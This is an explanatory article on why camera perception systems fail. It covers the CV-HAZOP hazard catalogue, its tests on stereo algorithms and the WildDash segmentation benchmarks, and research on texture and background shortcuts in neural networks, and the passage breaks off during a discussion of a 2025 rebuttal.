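# Optical hazards and the failures of neural-network perception

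## How camera perception works and what a hazard catalogue is for

Camera perception means working out facts about a scene from camera images, such as which objects are present, where they are and how far away they are. Driver-assistance systems, warehouse robots and assembly-line inspection cameras all depend on it. In a car, a perception mistake can kill someone, and such mistakes are hard to foresee, partly because the software can fail on images that people interpret easily.

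In 2015, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues at the Austrian Institute of Technology tried to anticipate such mistakes with a method from the chemical industry. Their paper, *CV-HAZOP*, catalogues more than 900 *visual hazards*, which are elements or relations in a scene, or in its recording, that experts know to be difficult for a vision algorithm. They tested the catalogue on programs with hand-written rules. Neural networks, which learn their rules from training data, have since taken over most of the work, and it is far from obvious that such a catalogue covers their failures.

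### From the lamp to the decision

When a car approaches a pedestrian at night, light from its headlamps weakens as it crosses the air (the *medium*), which may hold fog or rain. Brown's lecture slides, *Image Formation*, give the usual rule that intensity falls with the square of the distance, so a pedestrian twice as far away receives a quarter of the light. A dark coat reflects very little of that light, while a reflective strip reflects much more. The reflected light crosses the air again, passes through the windscreen and enters the lens, which focuses it on the sensor, a grid of light-sensitive cells. Each cell collects light during the exposure, and the electronics convert the amount into a number, from 0 to 255 in an ordinary 8-bit greyscale image.

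From this point on, the system works only with numbers. The algorithm uses them to produce an output, such as a box around part of the image with the label "pedestrian" and a distance. The planning software then uses that output to determine whether to brake.

As Wandell (2025) points out in *Foundations of Image Systems Engineering*, engineers can often compute the first half of the chain, from the scene to the sensor's numbers. They do this using the laws of optics and sensor physics. The second half, from the numbers back to the scene, requires inference because many different scenes could have produced the same numbers. The algorithm has to choose one, and its choice depends a great deal on where its rules came from.

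### Rules written by hand and rules learned from data

Stereo vision, which measures depth with two cameras side by side, shows what hand-written rules look like. The textbook by Torralba, Isola and Freeman, *Foundations of Computer Vision* (2024), explains it in the chapter *Stereo Vision*. A point on the pedestrian's coat lands at slightly different horizontal positions in the two images. The difference is the *disparity*, and it gives the depth:

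Z = fT / d

Here Z is the depth, f the focal length, T the distance between the cameras and d the disparity. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras half a metre apart, a disparity of 20 pixels means that the pedestrian is 25 metres away. If the program matches the wrong points and gets a disparity of 40 pixels, it calculates that the pedestrian is 12.5 metres away.

The geometry is easy, but finding the same point in both images is hard. The simplest rule takes a pixel in the left image and searches the same row of the right image for a pixel of equal brightness. This works badly. On a blank wall, hundreds of pixels match equally well, so sensor noise determines which one is chosen. A highlight on a car door shifts with the viewpoint, so the program measures the position of the highlight instead of the door. Some points are visible to only one camera. Programmers added rules to handle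 these problems, such as keeping only points where the image changes quickly whichever way the patch is moved, or smoothing the matching scores over neighbouring pixels without blurring across edges. Each rule rests on assumptions that an engineer can identify from the rule itself, such as that surfaces have texture or that a point looks similar from both viewpoints. Any situation that violates one of these assumptions is a hazard to record.

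A neural network can't be read in this way. It is a stack of *layers*, each of which takes the numbers from the layer before, forms weighted sums of them and passes the sums through a simple function. The first layer starts from the pixels and the last produces the answer. People design the stack, but training sets the weights, of which there may be many millions. During training, software feeds in images from a *training set*, on which people have usually marked the right answers. It compares the network's output with the marked answer and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller, repeating this until the network makes few errors on the training set. *Learned perception* is recognition by a model that got its rules in this way. The University of Michigan's lecture slides *Bias and ethics* use the phrase "Garbage in, garbage out" to describe how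 faults in the data end up in the weights.

For recognition, the designers also fix a list of categories in advance, such as car, cyclist and pedestrian. The network computes a number for each category, and the category with the largest number becomes the label. That number, scaled to look like a probability, is the network's *confidence*. The calculation does not ensure that answers given with 95% confidence are right 95% of the time, and an object that fits none of the categories still receives a number for every one.

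*A Survey on Deep Stereo Matching in the Twenties* (Tosi, Bartolomei and Poggi, 2024) reports that neural networks became the dominant approach to stereo vision in the late 2010s, after some twenty-five years of hand-designed algorithms. Newer designs such as *MLG-Stereo* (2026) build on vision transformers, which relate every patch of an image to every other patch. RAFT-Stereo, one of the influential networks in the survey, still searches along a single row, as the classical program did. It compares lists of learned features rather than brightness, multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products.

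The problems have changed as well. Tosi and colleagues report that stereo networks trained on computer-generated images often perform poorly on real photographs unless they receive further training on real ones. A network may fail on a sharp, correctly exposed photograph only because it differs from the training images, a problem that inspecting the lens would not reveal.

### A valve, a guideword and a list

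A *hazard and operability study*, or HAZOP, is a structured way for a group to imagine what could go wrong. The chemical company ICI developed it in the 1960s, according to the Institution of Chemical Engineers' guide *Effective revalidation of risk assessments delta HAZOP*. The international standard, IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), describes the procedure. A team starts from a full description of the system and divides it into parts. For each part, it states the *design intent*, what the part should do, in terms of properties such as flow, pressure or temperature. It then applies a fixed set of short prompts, called *guidewords*, to each property. The seven basic ones are "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than". The guidewords and properties form a grid, and the team leaves a cell empty if the combination makes no sense. For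 every other cell, the team asks what could cause that deviation from the design intent, what would follow, and whether anything already guards against it.

The New South Wales Department of Planning's *Hazardous Industry Planning Advisory Paper No 8 HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) uses an invented refinery as its worked example. The plant purifies dirty kerosene by boiling it in a column, and a valve controls how much flows in. The team applies the guideword "more" to the property "flow" in the feed pipe, and finds that too much kerosene could flow in if the flow controller develops a fault and opens the valve too far. The liquid in the column then rises and cools. The heater compensates until it reaches capacity, after which the liquid floods a pipe and the column stops working. Nothing in the design would warn the operator, so the team recommends an independent high-flow alarm and assigns the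 job to the instrument engineer. The team also considers "less flow" in the same pipe, finds that the heater can handle it, and moves on.

Nobody on the team needed to have seen such a flood. The Department wants the study done before the plant is built, when changing the design costs little.

Much the same method works for a camera. If the team replaces the flow with the brightness of a light source and keeps the guideword "more", it arrives at overexposure. People who test vision software particularly need such a list because they cannot test every possible image. Zendel and colleagues calculate that a small greyscale image of 640 by 480 pixels can take about 10^739,811 different forms. Most of these are noise, but even the meaningful ones are too many to count. The textbook remedy is to sort the possible inputs into classes and test one example of each, but nobody knows how to define the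 classes for images, such as the class of all pictures that show "not a car". Testers can instead use a list of hazards to find which difficult situations their images lack, and where ten images repeat a difficulty that one would have covered.

Test images are also expensive to make. Zendel's doctoral dissertation, *Test data for dependable computer vision applications* (2023), still treats the question of which aspects a robustness test needs as an open problem. In a talk abstract at Naver Labs Europe, Zendel calls for comparable scrutiny of test data for deep learning and for classical methods.

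The method's own guides describe its limits. According to the IEC standard, a study is only as good as the system description it starts from. If the description omits a part, the grid has no row for it. The New South Wales Department of Planning adds that the choice of guidewords strongly influences what a team finds. For self-driving cars, Hawkins writes in *Identifying hazardous system behaviour* that success depends on how people interpret the guidewords, and that there is little guidance on how to interpret them.

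### Lost information and misused information

Zendel and colleagues built their study on the idea that information flows from the scene to the algorithm, and they define hazards as all circumstances and relations "that cause a loss of information". This definition fits some failures exactly. Suppose a pedestrian crosses the road in front of a low sun. The sensor cells in that part of the image saturate, and they all output 255, the maximum value. They would output the same values if nobody were there, so that part of the image contains no information about the pedestrian.

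Information is lost when two scenes that call for different answers produce the same recorded numbers. No algorithm can then be right about both, because it receives the same input each time.

Now suppose that the pedestrian crosses at noon under thin cloud, bent over a loaded handcart. The image is sharp and well exposed, and anyone who looks at it sees a person pushing a cart. The network puts a box in the right place but labels it "cyclist". Here the numbers in the image differ from those a real cyclist would have produced, so the algorithm had the information it needed to tell the two apart and misused it.

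The difference matters in practice because the remedies have little in common. A carmaker can deal with sun glare by fitting a better sensor, adding a radar, or having the car slow down when the camera is blinded. These measures don't improve the label the network gives the handcart. Improving that requires changing the training data or the model.

In practice, information loss is a matter of degree. Glare usually leaves a faint outline, and whether that outline is enough depends on the person or algorithm interpreting it. The boundary also doesn't fall neatly between old and new algorithms. A classical stereo program cannot determine the distance to a blank wall, but a person looking at the same two pictures can often judge it from the skirting board. The catalogue is also broader than its definition, since it includes a mirrored scene that the algorithm treats as real, even though nothing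 need be missing from the image. Two narrower terms help distinguish the types of hazard. An *optical hazard* is a visual hazard that lies in the light, the medium, a surface, the lens or the sensor. A *semantic hazard* lies in what the scene contains or means, such as an unknown kind of object, a rare appearance or an odd setting.

### Three questions for every failure

To find out which failures a catalogue of this kind anticipates, one can put the same questions to each of them:

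1. Did light, medium, surfaces, optics or sensor depart from what was expected?
2. Did the recorded image still hold what a person needs to answer correctly?
3. Would an analyst reading the catalogue beforehand have been led to a test that exposes the failure?

No standard or paper prescribes these questions. They are a device made for the comparison of cases that follows.

The first question tests for an optical hazard, and the second tests whether information was lost from the image or was there but misused. The two answers can differ. They are yes and no when the sun is in the lens, and no and yes for the handcart. Both are yes for a pedestrian reflected in a shop window, since the surface is unusual and a person can still see that it is a reflection. Both are no for a pedestrian wholly hidden behind a parked van, since light and lens behave normally and the image does not contain the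 pedestrian. The catalogue also covers that case, under objects that hide other objects. The person in the second question sees only what the camera recorded, not the street. This makes the test approximate, because software can sometimes recover detail from a dark image in which a person sees only black.

A serious objection is that every failure has some physical description, because light makes every image. The handcart and the bent back send a particular pattern of light to the lens, and the network mislabels that pattern. An analyst could file the case under the object's texture with the guideword "other than", which means complete substitution and so fits nearly anything. On this view, a sufficiently determined analyst can always answer yes to the first question, and the catalogue covers every possible failure.

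The objection is valid within limits, and it is the reason for the third question. A description that fits every failure after the event doesn't help someone who has to choose test images beforehand. Zendel and colleagues set a better standard when they say that if the test data lack a hazard, its entry serves as an informal specification for a new test case. An entry can therefore be judged by what someone who has never heard of the failure would photograph after reading it. Given "Light source shines stronger than expected", that person would photograph pedestrians against the sun and discover the glare failure. Given "Texture other than expected", they might photograph a zebra, but probably not a pedestrian bent over a handcart, even though the entry describes the handcart well enough in hindsight.

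The third question requires judging what somebody would have done, and hindsight makes such judgements generous. The catalogue's instructions add to the difficulty because they encourage users to reword generic entries for their task and to add specialised ones, so a good analyst may find a failure with little help from the catalogue. A fair rule is to answer "yes" if the entry itself names the deviation that matters, "no" if the analyst would have had to know about the failure already, and "partly" for cases in between.

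## The CV-HAZOP catalogue tested on stereo vision and on neural segmentation

A hazard catalogue helps a tester only if algorithms make more mistakes where its hazards appear. Zendel's group checked this in 2015 on stereo vision programs with hand-written rules. In 2018 it used the same catalogue to build a test for neural networks that label driving scenes, and those results are much harder to interpret.

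### Following the light

Zendel and colleagues draw on three bodies of theory for their model of how information flows from the scene to the algorithm. Information theory supplies the overall picture: a transmitter sends a message, noise enters on the way, and a receiver has to work with whatever arrives. The sampling theorem concerns the step from continuous light to separate pixels. It states how finely one must sample a signal in order to reconstruct it. A camera that samples too coarsely records patterns that were never in the scene, such as ripples on a striped shirt. The rendering equation comes from computer graphics. In its usual form it gives the light that leaves a point x in the direction ω:

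L(x, ω) = E(x, ω) + ∫ f(x, ω′, ω) L′(x, ω′) cos θ dω′

Here E is the light that the point emits, L′ is the light that reaches it from direction ω′, and f describes how strongly the surface reflects that light towards ω. θ is the angle between the arriving light and the perpendicular to the surface, and the integral adds up the reflected light from all directions of arrival. Something can go wrong with each term. A lamp can be too bright (E), a surface can be too shiny (f), or light can arrive by way of another object, such as a mirror (L′). Graphics programmers use the equation to compute an image from a known scene, whereas the Austrian team used it to work out what can influence an image.

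In their model, information passes through seven *locations*: the light sources, the medium, the single object, several objects together, the camera's optics and mechanics, its electronics, and the algorithm. The team described these with 52 parameters. The medium, for example, has five: transparency, spectrum, texture, wave properties and particles. They combined every parameter with 17 guidewords, the seven basic ones and ten more for space and time, such as "where else" and "faster/slower". This gives 884 combinations. According to an article by Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger in *ERCIM News*, nine experts worked on the analysis for a year. Some combinations made no sense and others had several meanings, so the team ended up with 947 entries. The full online checklist has 1,470, according to Zendel's 2023 dissertation.

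The catalogue lists each entry under the location where the problem starts, even though the error appears only in the algorithm's output. Overexposure from too strong a lamp is therefore listed under the light source, and a glare spot on a shiny surface under the object.

### Marking the difficult parts of stereo images

For the stereo test, six computer vision experts first narrowed the list to entries relevant to computing the depth of every pixel from a single pair of greyscale images. The scenes could be indoors or on the road, and could include snow, fog and rain. The experts judged 289 of the 947 entries relevant and 552 not applicable. They could not decide on the remaining 106 by looking at the existing test images.

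They then searched three standard collections for the 289 hazards. They found 34 in 26 image pairs from the 2006 Middlebury collection, which shows indoor scenes, and 57 in 23 pairs from its 2014 successor. In the 194 pairs of KITTI, a collection of street scenes, they found 76, about a quarter of the relevant hazards. Most of the hazards they found involved overexposure, underexposure, missing texture or objects that hide other objects. Many effects of the medium, of the sensor and of several interacting light sources appeared in none of the three collections, so the test did not cover them.

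The experts outlined one example of each hazard in each collection where they found it, 236 outlines in all. To find out whether the outlined areas were harder than the rest, the team measured errors inside four kinds of mask:

- *shape*, the outlined area itself
- *box*, a rectangle of equal size with the same centre
- *rand*, the same rectangle at a random place in the image
- *all*, the whole image except a strip at the left border

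The random boxes are a control. Small patches might give odd error rates simply because they are small, in which case the random boxes would give odd error rates too.

Six stereo algorithms then computed depth for all the images. The simplest, SAD, adds up the brightness differences between two patches. The most recent, SCAA, combines matching scores from several image scales. None of the six used rules learned from data. The team counted a pixel as wrong if its disparity was off by two pixels or more, or if the algorithm produced no value. This threshold separates failed matches from small inaccuracies. For the camera in the earlier example, a two-pixel error places a pedestrian 25 metres away at about 23 or 28 metres.

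In the longer version of the study, which Zendel reprints in the dissertation, every algorithm had a higher error rate in the outlined areas than in the whole image, on every collection. The ratio of the two rates ranged from 1.07 to 2.31. Both extremes come from KITTI, where the measurements are least reliable. KITTI's true depths come from a laser scanner, which, like the cameras, fails on reflections, transparent objects and very dark materials. The scanner supplied a true depth for only 37% of the pixels in the outlined areas.

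To check that such differences were not chance, the team used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. For each image pair, one takes the difference between the error rates under two masks. One ranks the differences by size, gives each rank the sign of its difference, and adds the ranks up to get W. If the masks were equally difficult, W would lie near zero. Dividing it by its expected spread gives

z = W / √(N(N + 1)(2N + 1) / 6)

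where N is the number of differences that are not zero. With ten image pairs that all point the same way, W is 55 and z is about 2.8. The team's threshold was 1.96, which corresponds to a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists.

Five of the six algorithms showed a detectable difference between the outlined areas and whole images, with z values from 2.19 for cost-volume filtering to 5.95 for a method that compares each pixel with its neighbours. SCAA, the sixth, followed the same trend but reached only 0.87. The random boxes did not differ detectably from whole images, so the size of the patches does not explain the result.

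SCAA's errors probably varied too much from image to image for a test of this size to give a clear result. Zendel and colleagues observe that the older and faster algorithms tend to give the largest z values, so another explanation could be that better algorithms are less affected by the hazards. But on the 2014 Middlebury images, SCAA's error rate nearly doubled in the outlined areas, the largest relative increase of any algorithm there.

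The team also pooled all six algorithms and obtained a z of 9.64. That figure is less reliable than the separate ones because the algorithms worked on the same images, so their errors are not independent. A more basic limitation is that no second group of experts marked difficult areas without the catalogue. Any stereo engineer would have identified some of the hazards, such as a blank wall, without it. The study establishes that the hazards in the catalogue are hard for these programs, but it does not show how many of them a good engineer would have missed without the catalogue.

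Still, the catalogue does well on the three questions here. Surfaces and light departed from what the programs assume, and the experts went from an entry to a place in an image, as the third question requires. Only the second question has different answers for different cases, "yes" for the blank wall and "no" for a burnt-out patch of sky.

### From stereo programs to a stereo network

In a 2017 follow-up, also reprinted in Zendel's dissertation, the group rewrote the list as 117 specific hazards for stereo vision and searched five families of test data for them. They found 48 in at least one family. Another 50 appeared in none, including a cracked lens and a camera between two parallel mirrors. The group then ran a range of algorithms, including MC-CNN, which trains a neural network to judge whether two image patches match.

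For all of the algorithms, images with hazards were more often among the difficult ones, so the catalogue's hazards did affect a system with a learned part. But its network had learned only how to compare patches, and a blank patch gives it as little to compare as it gives a hand-written rule.

A stereo vision test also can't show whether the catalogue covers recognition mistakes, however many algorithms it includes, because stereo vision measures how far away things are without identifying them. If a person bends over a handcart 25 metres away, the correct stereo output is 25 metres, and the algorithm has no way to mislabel the person as a cyclist.

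### Entries that reach towards meaning

As well as lens and lighting problems, CV-HAZOP covers the algorithm as one of its locations. The experts treated the algorithm as thoroughly as the camera, and each of the seven basic guidewords produced a meaningful combination with every one of its parameters. Zendel and colleagues also knew that training data can mislead a recogniser. In their survey of earlier work, they cite a finding that typical poses and a lack of clutter in image collections produce unbalanced training sets. In *ERCIM News*, they include "unexpected objects" among their examples of challenging situations, next to transparent objects and noise.

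Several entries printed in Zendel's dissertation have little to do with optics:

| Location and parameter | Guideword | Deviation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object, complexity | More | The object is more complex than expected | The algorithm does not recognise it correctly |
| Objects, number | No | The number of objects is undecidable | The algorithm reports objects that do not exist |
| Algorithm, models | Part of | The models are incomplete | The algorithm misdetects objects |

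The entry on incomplete models comes closest to describing how neural networks fail. A network with no category for handcarts, for example, has an incomplete model. The entry can prompt an analyst to walk down a street with the network's list of categories and note which objects are missing from it. The catalogue therefore rates a "partly" for unfamiliar classes, since the analyst still has to think of the object. The entry helps much less when the network has the category but has learned it badly, because nobody can tell by inspecting millions of weights that the network fails to recognise people who are bending over as pedestrians.

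How the entry "more complex than expected" is interpreted depends even more on the reader. When the group rewrote the list for stereo vision, the related entry "less complex than expected" became a plain object without texture, such as a grey sphere, which was sensible because stereo vision depends on texture. A team working on recognition could interpret "more complex than expected" as a pedestrian with a handcart, but nothing in the wording suggests that example.

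The guideword "other than" has the same weakness, because it covers nearly everything, including a sofa on the motorway. Later researchers proposed guidewords specifically for learned perception, partly so that the method would give more direction.

Zendel and colleagues define information as data to which someone has assigned a meaning, and set aside the strict mathematical sense. They add that the algorithm itself can lose information, such as through rounding errors or integration. On a generous reading, a network that receives a clear picture of a handcart and outputs "cyclist" has lost information too. But that reading counts every wrong answer as a loss of information. The stricter sense, in which information is lost when two scenes produce the same numbers in the image, remains more useful for telling failures apart.

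### Driving images sorted by hazard

In *WildDash* (2018), Zendel, Honauer and colleagues applied the catalogue to *semantic segmentation*, in which an algorithm gives every pixel a label, such as road, person, truck or sky. They dropped most entries that concern changes over time and rewrote the rest for this task. Real images seldom allow a separate test for each entry, and it is often impossible to tell whether blur comes from motion or poor focus, so they merged the entries into ten hazard groups.

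For images, they used YouTube dashcam videos from many countries. From about 1,800 candidate frames, they chose 70 for a public set and 141 for a hidden benchmark. They rated each frame "none", "low" or "high" for every hazard group.

The usual score for this task is the *intersection over union*. For each label, this is the number of pixels the network labelled correctly, divided by the number that either the network or the human annotators gave that label. If a person covers 100 pixels and the network marks 100 pixels as "person", of which 60 are right, the score is 60/140, or 43%. The final score is the average over all labels.

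The group trained a network on 18,000 street images from the Mapillary Vistas collection and tested it on the benchmark, with these results:

| Hazard group | What it covers | None | Low | High | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overexposure | Glare, halos, areas that are too bright | 32.2 | 23.5 | 17.0 | 47% |
| Underexposure | Twilight, night, areas that are too dark | 31.5 | 31.0 | 20.8 | 34% |
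| Hood | The car's own bonnet in view | 32.9 | 27.8 | 22.4 | 32% |
| Blur | Motion, poor focus, compression | 29.0 | 32.2 | 26.6 | 17% |
| Distortion | Lens distortion, such as wide angle | 31.4 | 28.2 | 26.8 | 15% |
| Windscreen | Smudges, raindrops, reflections | 31.8 | 28.5 | 27.8 | 12% |
| Variations | Uncommon forms of familiar objects | 29.0 | 30.7 | 27.9 | 9% |
| Coverage | Snow, leaves and other changes to the road | 31.0 | 28.6 | 32.8 | 8% |
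| Occlusion | Objects cut off or partly hidden | 26.4 | 32.1 | 30.4 | 5% |
| Particles | Fog, mist, rain and snow in the air | 30.2 | 29.3 | 29.3 | 3% |

The three middle columns give the network's score, in per cent, on images with no, low or high severity of the hazard. The loss in the last column follows from the formula on the WildDash website, written here as a positive number:

loss = 1 − min(low, high) / max(none, low)

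(The formula printed in the 2018 paper arranges the terms differently and does not reproduce the paper's own figures.) For overexposure, this is 1 − 17.0/32.2, or 47%.

The formula uses the low-severity score in both the numerator and the denominator, so the loss can never be negative. Even a harmless hazard will show a small loss by chance. Images with the heaviest road coverage scored best of the three groups, yet the formula still gives an 8% loss. With only 141 images, losses below about 10% are very weak evidence that a hazard does harm.

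For overexposure and underexposure, however, the score drops steeply at high severity, and any reader of the catalogue would have photographed such scenes. The hood result is more puzzling, since a hood hides only the strip of road behind it. Frames with a visible hood also come from particular cars and cameras, and may differ from the others in ways that nobody recorded.

### The hazard group for unusual objects

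*Variations* is the most relevant group to the question of meaning. The WildDash website gives the example of unique cars, where the light and the lens behave normally and a person sees at once what the object is. The group also counts in the catalogue's favour, because the catalogue's creators started from their own entries and arrived at unusual-looking vehicles. The catalogue can therefore lead to such tests, at least when used by people who know it well.

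The score fell by only 1.1 points between images without unusual variants and images with severe ones. However, the score is poorly suited to showing whether networks cope well with odd vehicles. Glare can spoil the labels of a whole image, while an odd truck affects only its own pixels. The network can still label the road, the sky and the buildings correctly, so a mistake about one vehicle barely changes the average, even if it leads to a collision.

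Training data has a much larger effect. Zendel and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on similar numbers of images. One set came from Cityscapes, a collection from German and Swiss cities, and the other from Mapillary, which covers the whole world. On the WildDash benchmark, the Cityscapes network scored 15.4% and the Mapillary network 27.4%. Both were tested on the same images, with the same glare and raindrops, so the light and the lens cannot explain the difference.

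The group took the low Cityscapes score as a sign that this network cannot cope with visual hazards. That may be part of the reason, but the gap also appears on easier images. On Mapillary's public validation images, which are used to check networks and mostly show clear weather and daylight, the Cityscapes network scored 30.3% and the Mapillary network 50.2%. This is dataset shift, a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is later used on. For most of these images, the answer to the first of the three questions is "no" and the answer to the second is "yes". On the third, an analyst might think of checking where the training images came from, but not because of "Light source shines stronger than expected".

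Failures often have more than one cause. The larger Mapillary network did worst in tunnels, at 19.6%, and best at roundabouts, at 36.6%. The catalogue covers the darkness and uniform walls of tunnels, but not their rarity in the training data.

### An aquarium, an anthill and a blank wall

WildDash also contains 15 images on which the network ought to fail. Five are altered street scenes, for example upside down or with inverted colours. Five show noise or almost nothing, such as a white wall in close-up. The last five, which lie outside the task, show a cloudy sky, an anthill, a group photo indoors, an aquarium and a road scene made of toys. The idea of such *negative test cases* comes from software testing, where engineers give a program invalid input to see whether it reports an error.

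The road in an upside-down street scene is still a road, so a network should not lose marks for recognising it. The group therefore accepted either a label that a person would also consider right or no label for the area. On this basis the Cityscapes network scored 7.2%, the Mapillary network 12.9% and the network with the larger Mapillary training set 27.4%.

In the upper part of the upside-down image, the network's labels wavered between road and sky. The sky is at the top in nearly all its training images, so the network had learned to recognise sky partly by position. An analyst could reach this test through the guideword "reverse". The group chose the aquarium image for the benchmark differently, by writing down what the task covers and then looking for images outside that description. The group also found that the network's confidence was clearly lower on altered and out-of-scope images,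 and suggested using confidence to suppress unreliable labels.

### WildDash 2 and what more training changed

Four years later, Zendel, Schörghuber and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, published a version with 5,032 driving scenes from more than 150 countries. The new benchmark has 776 images, 144 of them negative test cases, which now include abstract paintings of driving scenes and an indoor volleyball match. The task is *panoptic segmentation*: the network labels every pixel and also separates one car or person from the next. The score, called panoptic quality, multiplies two factors:

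PQ = (average overlap of matched segments) × TP / (TP + ½FP + ½FN)

A predicted segment counts as matched (TP) if its intersection over union with a true segment of the same category is greater than 0.5. FP is the number of predicted segments without a match, and FN is the number of true segments that the network missed. Misidentifying a single truck therefore affects the score more than it did in 2018.

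This time the group tested each loss for significance with the Mann–Whitney test, which suits samples of unequal size. They compared a network trained on Mapillary alone with the same network after further training on a mixture of Mapillary and 3,618 WildDash 2 images.

| Hazard group | Images with high severity | Loss, Mapillary only | p-value | Loss after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
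| Coverage | 10.6% | 46.6% | 0.0002 | 21.0% |
| Particles | 1.9% | 30.0% | 0.0007 | 14.8% |
| Windscreen | 4.1% | 28.7% | 0.0015 | 26.3% |
| Underexposure | 6.7% | 28.4% | 0.0003 | 11.0% |
| Blur | 6.0% | 22.6% | 0.0028 | 15.5% |
| Overexposure | 8.2% | 15.7% | 0.0060 | 6.7% |
| Variations | 0.5% | 12.3% | 0.1502 | 6.1% |
| Hood | 18.9% | 8.8% | 0.0694 | 6.3% |
| Occlusion | 41.0% | 3.3% | 0.0202 | 2.6% |
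| Distortion | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0967 | 0.0% |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the hazard had no effect. The researchers set the threshold at 0.05, and seven of the ten hazard groups have p-values below it for the Mapillary network. This is the best evidence that the catalogue's optical hazards still cause problems for networks without hand-written rules.

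In the last column, the loss for dark images fell from 28% to 11%, although only the training had changed and the benchmark images were the same. Much of what the Mapillary network missed in the dark must therefore have been present in the images, which complicates the idea of lost information. For these failures, the answer to the first question is yes, and the answer to the second is largely yes. An optical hazard can expose a gap in the training data. The windscreen group hardly improved, which would fit smudges and reflections that hide the road, but a shortage of training examples could also explain it.

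The scores and the ranking of the hazards should not be taken as a description of current networks. Between the two studies, overexposure fell from first place to sixth and particles rose from last to second, after the group had changed the images, the network and the score. The hazards also affect the three networks on the WildDash website's undated panoptic leaderboard differently. Airborne particles lowered the score of one network by 22% and of another by 42%. For the third, unusual variants lowered the score by 18% and overexposure by only 7%. Broader training data may change the results again. In *MSeg*, Lambert, Liu and colleagues merged several labelled collections into one training set and report better generalisation to collections that the model had not seen, including WildDash.

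Images of unusual objects are hard to find. Zendel and colleagues searched public videos from around the world specifically for difficult scenes, but rated only 0.5% of their images, or about 25 out of 5,032, as high in variations. If these are spread evenly, the benchmark contains about four. A test on so few images can easily miss a real effect, so the 12.3% loss may be real or noise.

The group also tried to automate the search by training classifiers to detect each hazard. In the images set aside for checking, the classifier for overexposure found 41 of the 90 severe cases. The classifier for variations found none of its four severe cases and only seven of the 60 mild ones. The group notes that it had very few examples to learn from. But a program can also read brightness directly from the pixels, whereas it has to know what cars usually look like to spot an unusual one.

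## Texture and background used as shortcuts

The WildDash network that recognised sky partly by its position was using a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. Researchers have studied two other shortcuts, object texture and background, in much more detail. Both can mislead a network even in good light and through a clean lens, so they are hard to fit into a catalogue that follows the path of the light.

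### Why training rewards the grass

Suppose engineers train a network to tell cows from camels. They have 100 photographs of cows, 95 on grass and five on sand, and 100 of camels, 95 on sand and five on grass. A rule that ignores the animal and answers "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand gets 95% of the photographs right. The animal's outline would be a better guide, but it changes with pose and viewpoint, while grass looks much the same in all the pictures.

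Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error. With the usual measure of error, each picture pushes on a weight in proportion to the gap between the right answer and the network's confidence. Suppose the network is 95% confident in "cow" for every picture with grass. Each of the 95 cows on grass then pushes the weight for grass up by 0.05, and each of the five camels on grass pushes it down by 0.95. Both add up to 4.75, so the weight stays where it is. The ten exceptions still cause some error. The network could remove it by learning the shapes of the animals, but nothing in the training procedure stops it from memorising the ten pictures instead.

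Testing on photographs from the same collection won't reveal that the network relies on the background. About 95% of the cows in those photographs also stand on grass, so the rule that grass means "cow" scores about 95% again. But when the network is shown a cow on a beach, it labels the cow "camel" with 95% confidence.

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) show a commercial labelling service's results for three photographs of cows. For the photograph taken on an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For one seaside photograph, the top five labels included water, beach and seashore but no animal, and for the other the closest label was "mammal". Three photographs are too few to measure how often backgrounds cause such errors. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue that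 many failures of deep learning are symptoms of shortcut learning, and note that psychologists and teachers know similar behaviour in animals and students.

### A cat with the skin of an elephant

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested whether *convolutional neural networks* (CNNs), which pass small filters across an image, recognise objects by their shapes. It used images in which the shape belongs to one object and the texture to another. A common view at the time was that CNNs rely on shape, with early layers finding edges, later layers combining the edges into parts such as wheels, and the last combining the parts into objects such as cars.

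The experiment started with 160 photographs of objects on a white background and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin or rows of bottles. Four well-known CNNs trained on the ImageNet photo collection classified all of these pictures correctly. *Style transfer*, which alters an image until its layout matches one picture and its surface statistics match another, then combined them into 1,280 *cue-conflict* images in 16 categories. One has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, and ResNet-50, a widely used CNN with fifty layers, labelled it "Indian elephant" with 64% confidence.

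Ten people saw each image for 0.2 seconds, followed by a flash of noise, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The team scored people and networks in the same way:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time. AlexNet, the oldest of the four networks, came closest to people at 42.9%.

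A second experiment, with networks called BagNets, suggests why. BagNets can only use small patches of an image, so they cannot relate a head to a tail. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet's top five labels included the right one for 70% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. Patches this small show fur or metal but no outlines. Training on ImageNet therefore encourages networks to rely on texture, much as training on the 200 farm pictures encourages them to rely on grass.

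To stop training from rewarding reliance on texture, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every training photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. Textures such as fur and metal no longer predicted the label, and the BagNet scored only 10% on the repainted images. A ResNet-50 with an unchanged design, trained on the repainted images, chose shape over texture in 81% of cases.

Training on both kinds of image also reduced errors on corrupted images. A standard error score for 15 types of corruption fell from 76.7 to 69.3, although the training set contained none of them. The network improved on snow, frost and fog. Fog blurs fine texture before it hides an outline, and this result implies that the harm it does depends partly on which cue the network has learned.

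### The dispute over texture

For years researchers cited the experiment as proof that CNNs are "texture-biased". *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) raises three objections to it. The transferred "texture" also carries colour and pieces of outline. It covers the background as well as the object, so it takes up more of the image than the shape does. And people gave their answers by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

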